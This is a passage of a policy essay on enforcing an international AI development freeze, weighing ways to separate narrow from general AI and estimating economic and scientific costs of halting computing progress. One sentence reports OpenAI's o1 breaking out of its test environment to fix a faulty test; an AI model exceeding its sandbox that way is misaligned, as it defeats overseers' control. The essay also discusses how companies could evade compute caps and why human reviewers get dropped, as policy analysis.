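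The rules would be stricter for systems with more of these properties. Developers could freely train a system that is strong in only one. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training run with a national authority, and before release they would need independent audits and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. For a system strong in all three, they would need approval of a safety and security plan before training began. Only systems above the compute caps (10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running) would be banned outright.

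Aguirre relies heavily on liability law. Developers of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and their executives could face criminal charges for the worst conduct. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that its compute was no more than a tenth of the caps. He hopes that most companies would decline to build full AGI on those terms. Courts could also order dangerous projects to stop.

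A rule based on a model's domain would place few new restrictions on narrow AI. AlphaFold's developers would have faced no conditions on training, and self-driving cars would stay under roughly their current regulations. Unlike a compute threshold, this rule would let a biology model grow by a factor of several hundred as long as it remained limited to biology.

The definitions are imprecise, though. Aguirre counts MuZero as strongly general. MuZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and a set of video games, and most people would call it a game player. He doesn't count image generators as strongly general, even though they can draw almost anything. A company with good lawyers could probably argue that its product falls outside at least one of the three categories.

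Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He classed GPT-4 as passive, but the leading models in METR's tests now complete long software tasks on their own. Those models probably have all three properties, so the strictest tier short of a ban, which he designed for future AGI, would cover products already on the market.

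Tests of ability also come late, because regulators can't test a model until it exists. By then, people will want to use it and others will try to steal it. Aguirre warns against developing systems first and deciding afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe, so he keeps the compute caps as a backstop.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a more extreme version of this difficulty. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the decision again depends on compute.

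### Approved methods and named exemptions

The MIRI agreement handles narrow AI case by case. A developer who wants a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code, data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an official list. The coalition could presume approval, or allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the agreement's director-general deems safe. ESM3 could go ahead under such an exemption.

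Developers could also adapt existing general-purpose models with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, or about ten weeks of computing on 16 H100s. A company that wanted to turn an old chatbot into an assistant for radiologists might never need an exemption, though it would need approval for any training above 10^22 FLOP.

Politics could easily undermine the arrangement. The November draft gives every member of the executive council a veto, and the members would initially be the United States and China. Either could block an exemption that mainly helped the other's car makers or drug companies. Under the earlier draft that accompanies the book, an exemption would need ten votes from a council of fifteen. An ordinary run would also be approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked.

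The list of approved techniques would slow down research that isn't aimed at AGI. Suppose a chemist invents a better way to train models of drug molecules. She can try it in training runs below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone. But to use it on a model the size of ESM3, which takes about a hundred times as much compute, she must first persuade the coalition to add it to the list.

She would also have to comply with the research ban, which exempts work on particular applications only if it does not "advance general cognitive capabilities". Often nobody knows whether a method advances them until someone tries it on a general model, which the ban would forbid.

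Scher and colleagues would set up an office to rule on borderline projects and answer researchers' questions, much as the American nuclear security agency decides what counts as a nuclear secret. Organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from banned research could have auditors permanently on site. This is probably the most workable of the rules, because officials can correct a bad decision without renegotiating the treaty. It also depends more than the others on those officials being quick and fair, and a small company with an unusual idea would have the least influence over them.

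### Shared chips, methods and staff

Every rule for separating narrow AI from general AI misjudges some systems, but such a rule can still be workable. Some systems are hard to classify, so any rule will ban a few harmless ones. A legal alcohol limit for drivers also stops some people who could have driven home safely, and it is still a workable law. The claim that no workable rule exists is much stronger, because it means that any rule strict enough to stop AGI would also ban most useful AI. A freeze has less room for error than an alcohol limit, because its supporters think that a single dangerous model could be fatal, but it can tolerate banning many harmless systems.

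One argument that narrow and general AI can't be separated is that they run on the same chips and use much the same methods. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide in a sequence just as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. Developers can then fine-tune either model on a smaller set of labelled examples.

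Narrow and general AI research also overlap in staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Tracking only the company researchers would hardly affect most specialists in narrow AI, but tracking everyone who attends the conferences would extend the research ban to most university departments that work on AI.

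A workable line between narrow and general AI may still be possible. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, even though the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while no instrument measures how general a model is. The nearest substitute is to check what data a model was trained on, which works well for protein models but badly for models trained on text.

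Shared methods are a bigger problem for the research ban. Evo 2 uses a new network design that combines two older techniques and can process a million letters of DNA at once. Chatbot developers also want their models to handle very long inputs. If the coalition approves such a design for biologists, anyone planning a secret chatbot can read about it too. Approving a method for only one field would bind law-abiding companies, but others could still use it elsewhere. Exempt research would therefore keep *g*, the yearly factor by which methods cut compute needs, somewhat above 1, and the compute limits would have to keep falling. The stronger claim is more plausible for research than for models, because inspectors can examine a model's training data but can't stop an idea from being useful elsewhere.

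### Joining narrow tools into a general system

The engineer Eric Drexler described a different route to general AI in a 2019 report on what he called Comprehensive AI Services. He imagined a large and growing collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task, with some developing new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, though none of them would be such an agent.

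Drexler offered this as a more realistic picture of how AI would develop, and in some respects a safer one, not as a way to evade a ban. He didn't dismiss the danger from agents, whose importance is "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. The post itself warns that if people learn to build a safe AGI out of tools, others can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent.

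A complete set of the services Drexler describes would match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, which makes it AGI by the usual definition. But inspectors who examined the models one at a time would find only permitted narrow AI. A company could therefore build AGI under a freeze by training each part below the 10^24 FLOP limit, getting approval for each and connecting them afterwards.

Aguirre welcomes systems like this. He cites Drexler's model and argues in Keep The Future Human that people could understand and monitor a system of separate parts better than one enormous network. He admits that building one would take more engineering effort, and sees the compute caps as a way to make that effort worthwhile. The caps apply to all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every network involved, so a company couldn't stay under the limit by splitting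 a big model into pieces.

At 10^27 FLOP, though, the total could include more than 900 models the size of ESM3. The count also restarts wherever a human significantly changes what passes between the parts. This exception suits Aguirre's aim of keeping people closely involved, but a company could exploit it by hiring staff to make superficial edits.

A collection of tools also needs a general planner to choose among them and combine their results. Such planners already exist, so a ban on new general models would not be enough to prevent their use. The MIRI agreement would leave today's chatbots running, and these can call other programs, search the web and write code to connect one tool to another. If developers kept adding better narrow tools, a chatbot that nobody had retrained since 2026 would become more useful every year, and perhaps more dangerous.

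It is unclear whether combining narrow models would ever produce AGI. Most narrow tools, such as protein models, add nothing to a chatbot's ability to run a company or design a better AI. Still, people could get around any rule that judges each model separately by combining permitted models. A rule that judges whole systems would close that gap, but inspectors would have to monitor how people connect their models for as long as the freeze lasted.

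### Why users turn tools into agents

The last argument concerns autonomy. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could stay in "tool mode", like Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Karnofsky divided the job into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best. It then either shows that action to a person, as a tool, or carries it out, as an agent. Programmers can choose the safer version of the second step.

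The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first on economic grounds. Having a person approve every action takes time, and that delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an AI 90 minutes and a human check adds 10. Dropping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes 54 seconds, and dropping the check makes the whole job about twelve times as fast. A company that keeps its human reviewers would then have trouble competing with one that doesn't.

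The reviewers may not be much use. In "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving its answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. When acting does help, the agent does better because it can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment to settle a doubt, or spend longer on the hard part of a problem. Statisticians see a similar effect when they adjust a study as results come in, which can make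 some estimates at least 50% more efficient than a simple fixed design.

Events have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress in coding and mathematics, works by rewarding successful actions. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They add that models tend to act more like agents as training makes them more effective, so developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

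*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could become an agent even if its developer never intended it. Somebody asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, which include the AI itself. The AI may be better at the job than anyone else involved, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A person who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent. This applies to an AI that makes broad plans about the world, but not to ESM3, whose users ask it for proteins.

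That limitation also matters for Branwen's case. Autonomy and generality are different properties. GPT-4 was general but mostly waited for instructions, and a self-driving car is a narrow agent. Pressure to remove human reviewers would lead to more autonomous cars, trading programs and laboratory robots, but it wouldn't make a protein model general. Branwen's argument therefore weakens Aguirre's plan to allow general AI that stays passive much more than his plan to allow capable AI that stays narrow.

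Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that the pressure will always be there. He therefore doesn't claim that the line can't hold, even for general models. Constant pressure would make the line unworkable only if governments couldn't resist it, which depends on how well they can enforce the rules.

Enforcement would be hard because turning a tool into an agent may take no training. A user can give an existing chatbot access to a computer, write a program that feeds its answers back to it, and tell it to keep going. No compute threshold would detect this. The definition of frontier methods in the book's draft treaty excludes prompting and other methods that don't change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues' commentary on the November draft goes further and includes advances in the algorithms used to run models, but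 a ban on research wouldn't stop users from applying techniques that are already public.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* describes a delayed risk of allowing tools and banning agents. The permitted tools would keep getting better at forecasting and planning, and whoever eventually built an agent could plug them in and make a sudden leap. The post considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the tools are still weak. A freeze couldn't do the first, but it could do the second by not exempting planning tools. Businesses would lose some useful software for logistics and strategy, but models that predict proteins or the weather would be unaffected.

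## What a halt in computing progress would cost the economy

If governments couldn't limit a freeze to AI, they would have to halt progress in chips and general software as well. Existing computers would keep running, but next year's would be no faster, smaller or cheaper. Nobody has tried this, so the best guide to the cost is how much improvements in computers have added to economic growth in the past. That measure leaves out whatever future AI might add.

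### How economists credit computing with growth

Growth accounting is a method of dividing economic growth among its causes. It starts from a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs used to make it. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, use a version that separates computing from other equipment:

Y = A L^a K^b IT^c

Y is output, L is labour, and IT is information technology, which here means computers, software and communications equipment. K is all other capital, such as buildings and lorries. A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input, and economists usually set each exponent equal to that input's share of income.

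In terms of growth rates, the formula becomes a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + a × (growth of L) + b × (growth of K) + c × (growth of IT)

The last term is computing's contribution as a tool. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) puts IT's share of US business income at about 6.4% in 2005–12. With *c* set to that share, doubling the stock of computing raises output by only about 4.5%. The tenth doubling also adds 4.5%, but it takes 512 times as much extra computing as the first. Computing has kept contributing to growth only because its quantity has risen exponentially, which businesses could afford because prices kept falling.

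Computing also contributes through the industries that make it. When a chip factory produces better chips with the same staff and equipment, total factor productivity (A) rises for the whole economy. Economists measure this effect by multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its size relative to the economy.

### Estimates from 1974 to 2024

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel added the two effects together and compared the total with the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour worked. From 1974 to 1995, IT contributed 0.77 percentage points of the 1.56% yearly growth in American businesses outside farming. In the boom from 1995 to 2004, it contributed 1.50 points out of 3.06. From 2004 to 2012, its contribution fell to 0.64 points out of 1.56.

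The boost after 2004 was less than half as large as during the boom, but it still made up 41% of all productivity growth because everything else had slowed down too. Part of the decline came from factories moving abroad. The share of American business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips had fallen by more than 70% since 2000. A worldwide freeze would also stop progress in the foreign factories, and American statistics would only partly measure that cost.

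Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a finding that IT has provided more than a third of productivity improvements since 1974. That figure is conservative, since estimates by Byrne and colleagues imply a share of about 48% from 1974 to 2012.

The newest official accounts from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) show that output grew by 2.33% a year from 1997 to 2024. The use of computer and communications hardware contributed 0.22 percentage points of that growth, and the use of software another 0.20. Productivity gains among computer and electronics manufacturers added 0.17 points. These manufacturers provided over a quarter of all growth in total factor productivity, though they make up only about 1.5% of the economy. Including productivity gains in the industries that publish software, process data and design computer systems brings the total to about 0.74 points, or nearly a third of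 output growth. This total is slightly too high because the accounts put newspapers in the same industry as software publishers.

Computer hardware contributed 0.13 points a year as a tool from 1997 to 2021 but only 0.04 from 2021 to 2024, while software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software's recent contribution was higher still, at one percentage point of the 2% yearly growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. Their estimate is larger because they also count research aimed at improving software, which the official accounts put under research and development. They interpret the recent surge as an early effect of AI, so adding their whole estimate to a separate forecast of AI's benefits would count some of the gains twice. Software has contributed much less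 in Europe. On a narrower measure that leaves out most American software research, it contributed 0.47 points a year in the United States from 2015 to 2019 and about 0.2 in ten EU countries.

Other estimates are higher because they count more things as digital, or count them differently. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2016) reports a calculation by David Byrne and Carol Corrado that IT contributed 1.4 points a year from 2004 to 2014, about twice the figure from Byrne's earlier work with Oliner and Sichel. ITIF (2020) also reports an estimate that the digital economy accounted for 86% of recent growth in American labour productivity. Without digital progress, that growth would probably fall by less than 86%, because businesses that couldn't buy better computers would spend some of the money on other improvements.

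### Azar's estimate for smaller electronics

The lowest estimates come from a much narrower question. In *Moore's Law and Economic Growth*, Azar (2021) asks how productive the American economy would be if electronics were as powerful as they are today but as large as they were in the 1960s. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers achieved this mainly by making transistors smaller.

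In Azar's model, a manufacturer chooses which components to combine in a product, and their total weight can't exceed a limit. A two-pound electronic control unit fits in a 4,000-pound car, but a 5,500-pound supercomputer doesn't. As electronics shrink, the number of combinations that fit grows exponentially, and some of the new ones are better than any that fit before.

Azar used data on product weights and on what industries buy from one another to calculate how many combinations each industry could make. A 1% increase in an industry's possible combinations was associated with only a 0.004% increase in its productivity, but the number of combinations had grown enormously.

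Miniaturisation provided between 11.74% and 18.63% of growth in total factor productivity from 1960 to 2019. Only the higher figure includes the benefits that one industry's gains bring to its customers. For 1990 to 2019, the range is 18.91% to 30.03%. These are shares of a small number, because total factor productivity grows much more slowly than output per hour. Over the full period, miniaturisation added only 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity.

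The estimate is designed to exclude the gains from faster processors and larger memories, so it leaves out part of the cost of freezing chips. It also assumes that weight is the main obstacle to putting electronics into products, which is more plausible for cars than for banks.

### When processors stopped getting faster

All these estimates share a weakness. Firms that buy more computers may be more productive because they have better managers, and growth accounting can't separate the effect of the computers from that of the management. Neil Thompson of MIT avoided this problem by studying an engineering failure that affected almost every computer user at once. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a short MIT summary, describes the idea, and Thompson's early draft, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, gives the details.

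For decades, each new generation of processors ran faster than the last, so existing programs sped up without anyone changing them. In 2002 Intel, which made most of the world's processors, said it expected its chips to go from 4 gigahertz (four billion cycles a second) to 10. But faster chips produced so much heat that they would eventually have melted. In October 2004 Intel gave up on faster versions of its main processor, and in May 2005 it released a chip with two processors, or cores, instead of one.

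A second core speeds up a program only if the program can split its work between the two, and most software couldn't. Even Stata, a statistics program that its developers had rewritten for multicore chips, ran a typical command only 2.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. Some commands ran 6.5 times as fast, but others barely improved because each step needed the result of the one before.

The change therefore split firms into two groups almost by accident. Those using parallel software kept getting faster computing, while the rest saw much less improvement. Firms could hardly have planned for the change, because Intel hadn't, and they couldn't quickly switch programs, because different programs did different jobs.

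Thompson matched company accounts to survey data on the software used at 6,600 Swedish business sites from 2001 to 2007. To find out which kinds of software were parallel, he sent a questionnaire to about 300 computer scientists, and about a fifth replied. He gave each site the average parallelism score of its software and measured how much its firm's total factor productivity growth changed between 2002–03 and 2005–07.

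Before the switch to multicore chips, firms with more and less parallel software had similar productivity levels and growth rates. After the switch, a firm whose software was one standard deviation more parallel, which is a large difference, had productivity growth about 0.75 percentage points a year faster. Between the switch and 2007, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points more in total at firms in the most parallel third than at firms in the least parallel third.

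Thompson also ran the comparison on 2001–03, before the new chips existed, and found no effect. When he randomly shuffled the high- and low-parallelism labels 10,000 times, only 2.9% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. The result also held when he let each industry follow its own path from year to year.

The study has weaknesses. Only about 35% of the sample had complete enough accounts for the full analysis, and the firms with more parallel software were smaller on average. The scores ignore how heavily each site used each program, so an accounting system that ran all day counted the same as an unused tool. Thompson also measured productivity using sales, and some of the gains may have come from taking customers from slower rivals, which would add nothing to the economy as a whole.

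In other ways the comparison understates the value of better chips. Every firm still got larger on-chip memory and other improvements, so progress never stopped completely for the slower group. Earlier research that Thompson cites also suggests that firms take about five years to get the full benefit of new computing, so the data, which end in 2007, probably miss some of that benefit.

The experiment compares firms with one another, so it can't give a national figure for the cost of a freeze. But it is good evidence that progress in chips causes productivity to rise. In the interview *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022), Thompson said economists may have systematically underestimated the effect.

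### From slower growth to lost income

Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year, close to the 2.2% that BLS, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports for American businesses in 2025. After *t* years, income is e^(0.02t) times today's. If computing provides a share *s* of that growth and a freeze removes all of it, income is only e^(0.02(1−s)t) times today's. Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of income left, so the loss is

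1 − e^(−0.02st)

After 20 years, the loss is about 5% if computing accounts for 12% of economic growth, 7% if it accounts for 19%, and 12% if it accounts for 33%. In the last case, someone earning $50,000 today would earn about $65,400 after 20 years instead of $74,600. People would still be richer than they are now, but the shortfalls over the 20 years would add up to about 15 months' output.

The first two shares match Azar's, but using them this way exaggerates his result because his percentages apply to total factor productivity, which grew by about 0.6% a year over his period, not 2%. Using computing's contribution in percentage points is safer. If computing adds *p* points a year to growth, the loss after *t* years is 1 − e^(−pt/100).

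| Estimate | Period | Points a year | Loss after 20 years | Loss after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar, smaller electronics, low | 1960–2019 | 0.07 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Azar, smaller electronics, high | 1960–2019 | 0.12 | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| BEA, hardware only | 1997–2024 | 0.39 | 7.5% | 18% |
| Byrne and colleagues, all IT | 2004–12 | 0.64 | 12% | 27% |
| Bontadini and colleagues, software | 2017–24 | 1.0 | 18% | 39% |
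| Byrne and colleagues, all IT | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 26% | 53% |

The BEA row combines the use of hardware with the productivity gains of electronics manufacturers. Azar's rows are probably too low even for miniaturisation alone, because they leave out the extra investment in buildings and machines that higher productivity encourages. Including that investment raises his estimate of the 20-year loss to between 2% and 3.5%.

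The most reasonable starting point is the 0.64 points from 2004 to 2012. It covers both hardware and software, avoids the boom of the late 1990s, and mostly predates modern AI. It is also close to the half-point slowdown in the earlier illustration. Whether it is a good forecast depends on how much progress computing would have made without a freeze, and on how well businesses could do without that progress.

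### Why the loss could be smaller

Chips were already improving more slowly. In the interview, Pethokoukis and Thompson discuss how general-purpose processors once improved by 52% a year but now improve by 3.5%, by one measure. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* adds that the cost per transistor began to level off after 2011, that a leading chip factory costs more than $10 billion, and that chip research took about eight times as much effort in 2015 as in 1995. A freeze would release those engineers and that money for other work, a benefit that isn't counted in growth accounting.

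From 2021 to 2024, hardware used as a tool, including communications equipment, added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. If it would otherwise have kept adding that much, losing the whole contribution would lower income by only 2% after 20 years. But three years is a short period to extrapolate from, and the figure leaves out productivity gains in making the hardware.

Computing would also still contribute to growth during a freeze, because firms could buy more computers even if they stopped improving. If firms' stock of existing kinds of machines and programs grew as fast as output per hour, IT would provide about 0.1 of the 0.64 points. Software's contribution would probably fall less than hardware's, because the official accounts count every program that a business buys or writes, and most of these don't need new methods. A hospital, for example, could still write a better booking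 system in 2045 using the programming techniques of 2026.

Firms would also have a strong reason to make better use of the computers they had. After several years without faster processors, the film studio DreamWorks rewrote much of its animation software in 2008 with Intel's help, and it ran 70% faster. According to Thompson's draft, firms seldom did this while they could get the same gain by waiting for new chips. Rewriting a program gives a one-time gain, but many businesses have never tried it.

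Some of the gains from today's computers are still to come, so a halt in progress may not slow productivity growth immediately. If the slowdown starts after five years, the 20-year loss at 0.64 points a year falls from 12% to about 9%. The delay between the arrival of personal computers in the early 1980s and the productivity boom that began in 1995 was much longer than five years.

*Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown* (Azar, 2022) finds that the gains from miniaturisation came mostly between 1985 and 2005 and were negligible afterwards, because electronics were by then small enough for almost every industry. This suggests another reason the loss from a freeze might be small, since further progress is worth less if businesses have already adopted nearly everything useful. But it conflicts with the argument that businesses could draw on unused improvements during a freeze, because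 they would have fewer left. The saturation argument is strongest for the size of electronics and applies much less to software, whose contribution has recently grown.

### Why it could be larger

Growth accounting does not attribute to computing the improvements it makes possible in other industries. When a supermarket chain becomes more productive by reorganising its warehouses around a new stock-control system, much of the gain is counted as progress in retail. From 1995 to 2004, productivity outside the industries that make IT added 0.90 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.13 before that period and 0.06 after it. Nobody knows how much of that rise came from computers, but the timing suggests that some of it did.

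Byrne and colleagues project future growth with a model in which progress in computing also encourages businesses to invest more. In their main projection, labour productivity grows by 1.8% a year. If progress in hardware, software and chips is set to zero in their equations, growth falls to about 0.5%. Income after 20 years would then be about 22% lower, nearly twice the loss implied by their figures for 2004–12. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about a freeze today, because they assumed that prices of computers and software would fall faster than they had since 2005, and progress in general-purpose chips has since slowed.

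Economists also disagree about how fast computing has improved. To measure the growth of IT, they divide spending by a price index adjusted for quality. If a new chip costs the same as the old one but does twice as much, the index should show the price of computing falling by half. An index that misses this improvement makes the stock of computing appear to grow more slowly than it did.

The official American price index for processors fell by about 50% a year from the late 1990s to 2007, but by 2012 it was barely falling. Byrne and colleagues suspected that this was because Intel had changed how it priced its chips. Intel used to cut the list price of old chips when better ones came out. Later it often left the list price alone, though buyers were probably getting discounts. Byrne and colleagues calculated a new index using only each chip's price when it first went on sale, and found that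 quality-adjusted prices fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. Tests of processor speed support this finding, with performance improving by about 30% a year from 2001 to 2012.

The economist Flamm argues that the slowdown was real. He finds that prices fell more slowly for memory chips, for chips made to other companies' designs, and for Intel's processors, and he notes that most of the contrary evidence also concerns Intel. Before the slowdown, the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year, according to *Measuring Moore's Law*.

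Both could be right, since one company's processors can improve quickly while improvement in memory and other chips slows. Software prices are even less certain. Byrne and colleagues report that official prices for custom software were rising while quality-adjusted prices for packaged software fell substantially. If quality has improved more than the official figures show, the table understates what a halt would cost.

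### How much of this an AI freeze would stop

The table estimates the loss from a complete halt to computing progress. An AI freeze would stop only the part that comes from AI chips and AI methods. If it stopped a quarter of the historical 0.64 points, the loss would be about 3% of income after 20 years. If it stopped a tenth, the loss would be close to 1%. Nobody has measured this fraction, but it has probably risen since 2012 because AI now accounts for more of the progress in software, as Bontadini and colleagues argue.

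A freeze might also begin narrowly and widen later. At a yearly factor *g* of 1.1, consumer chips would become a problem after about 14 years. If governments waited until then to halt all progress in ordinary computing, and the halt lowered growth by 0.64 percentage points a year, income in year 20 would be about 4% lower than without the wider halt, compared with 12% lower if the wider halt had begun at the start. By year 50, the loss from the delayed halt would be about 21%.

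## What science would lose

Economic growth figures leave out much of what computers do for science, because mathematical proofs have no market price and most people get weather forecasts for free. Some of the losses are easier to see in other units, such as degrees of error in a temperature forecast.

### Why steady progress needs exponential computing

Thompson and colleagues use a production function that separates computing from other equipment. They also collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. Within each field, every tenfold increase in computing power was associated with roughly the same gain in performance, regardless of how much was already in use. Computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement.

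| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share explained by computing | Yearly growth in computing used | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Computer Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% | 51% | 18–22 for each forecast length |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% | 5 |
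| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% | 33 |

Elo points measure playing strength, and 242 points is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster. The protein score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one.

The weather figures come from NOAA, the American agency that runs the national forecasts. For forecasts three days ahead, the fitted line is

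E = 5.0 − 0.33 log10(C)

where *E* is the average error in degrees Fahrenheit and *C* is computing power in gigaflops, or billions of operations a second. With a million gigaflops, the error is about 3.0 degrees. Nine million more gigaflops cut it to 2.7, but the next third of a degree takes another 90 million. If NOAA added the same amount of computing every year, its forecasts would improve more and more slowly. They improved steadily because its computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

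Weather forecasters need so much computing because their programs divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each block affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. The leading European forecasting centre shrank its blocks from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Small errors in the starting measurements can grow into large ones, so forecasters run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100.

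The percentages in the table probably overstate computing's contribution. Satellites, weather stations and the physics in the programs all improved over the same decades, and a straight-line fit can't separate their effects from those of faster machines. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect directly. NOAA, for example, can let a new method run for two hours when a real forecast would allow only one, to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. Such tests are good evidence that computing improves forecasts, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement it caused.

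The protein and oil figures are much weaker. Out of about 200 papers on protein folding, Thompson and colleagues could work out the computing used in only five, and two of those described versions of AlphaFold, which introduced new methods as well as using more computing. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the records of three other companies were too sparse or looked unreliable. It includes an estimate that BP's success rate with a fixed amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. At that pace even a 100% success rate would reach zero in about seven years, so the estimate can't be used to predict the effects of a long freeze.

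### Ten years without faster forecasting computers

NOAA's computing power grew by a factor of 10^0.18 each year. Over ten years that makes 10^1.8, or 63 times, so the improvement that a ten-year halt would forgo is

0.33 × 1.8 ≈ 0.6 degrees Fahrenheit

In 2017, temperature forecasts made three days ahead were off by an average of 3.0 degrees. If computing power stopped growing, the error would stay at that level instead of falling to 2.4 degrees after ten more years of growth. That projected decline matches the past rate of about 0.6 degrees a decade, based on a drop of 2.8 degrees in the 45 years before 2017.

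The lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted to longer forecasts imply that, with 15 times the computing power, a four-day forecast would be as accurate as a three-day forecast is now. Ten years of growth in computing would therefore give farmers and power companies a little over one extra day's notice. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that having forecasts at all is worth $31.5 billion a year to Americans, but the last half a degree of accuracy is presumably worth much less.

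NOAA could respond by buying more computers of the existing kind. Doubling the number would recover about a tenth of a degree, at twice the cost in hardware and electricity. Recovering the full loss would take 63 times as many machines.

Progress might slow even without a freeze. If NOAA's computing grew only as fast as general-purpose processors now improve, at 3.5% a year, its forecasts would improve by about 0.05 degrees in ten years instead of 0.6. Most further gains would have to come from specialised chips, larger budgets or better methods. AI developers use much the same specialised chips, so even a freeze limited to AI would slow forecasting somewhat.

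It is uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond these five fields. Thompson and colleagues expect it to be common because scientists in many fields use computers in similar ways, to make finer approximations or to repeat an analysis from different starting conditions.

### Supercomputers under inspection

An AI freeze would let existing scientific computers keep running, but nearly all the large ones would be subject to inspection. The MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 16 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster above the limit. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would also exceed it, so the rules could cover a single university department.

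Oil companies own some of the machines in Thompson and colleagues' records. Eni's runs at 18.6 petaflops and ExxonMobil's at 26, which are 1.2 and 1.6 times the limit without adjusting for the number of bits. But the draft weights each operation by its number of bits, and engineers usually rate supercomputers in higher-precision 64-bit arithmetic. If those ratings are for 64-bit arithmetic, the two machines run at 4.7 and 6.6 times the limit.

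Owners of monitored chips could still run simulations and existing AI models. Inspectors would monitor the chips using cameras, power measurements and lists of declared jobs, and would rerun some of those jobs to confirm that the results matched. A university with a small cluster might have to move its chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because researchers who rent cloud computers already work that way.

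The coalition could also restrict how the chips operate. Disabling low-precision arithmetic would slow AI training without affecting most physical simulations, which generally use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Slowing the links between chips would harm science much more. Scher and colleagues suggest this measure because training needs faster links than inference does, but weather simulations need fast links too. Each block of atmosphere depends on the blocks around it, so the chips have to exchange results at every step.

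Another clause calls for countries to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, although many supercomputers combine the two. Scher and colleagues accept that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together. They would also allow different checks at sensitive sites, since military and intelligence agencies may refuse to let foreign inspectors watch their computers.

Inspections would take up scientists' time and some of their privacy. Over decades, the ban on designing better AI chips would probably harm their work more. Eni's supercomputer contains 3,200 Nvidia graphics processors from the same family as the H100. Under the agreement, Eni could replace them as they wore out, and perhaps add a few, but the designs would stop improving.

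### The research that a ban would cover

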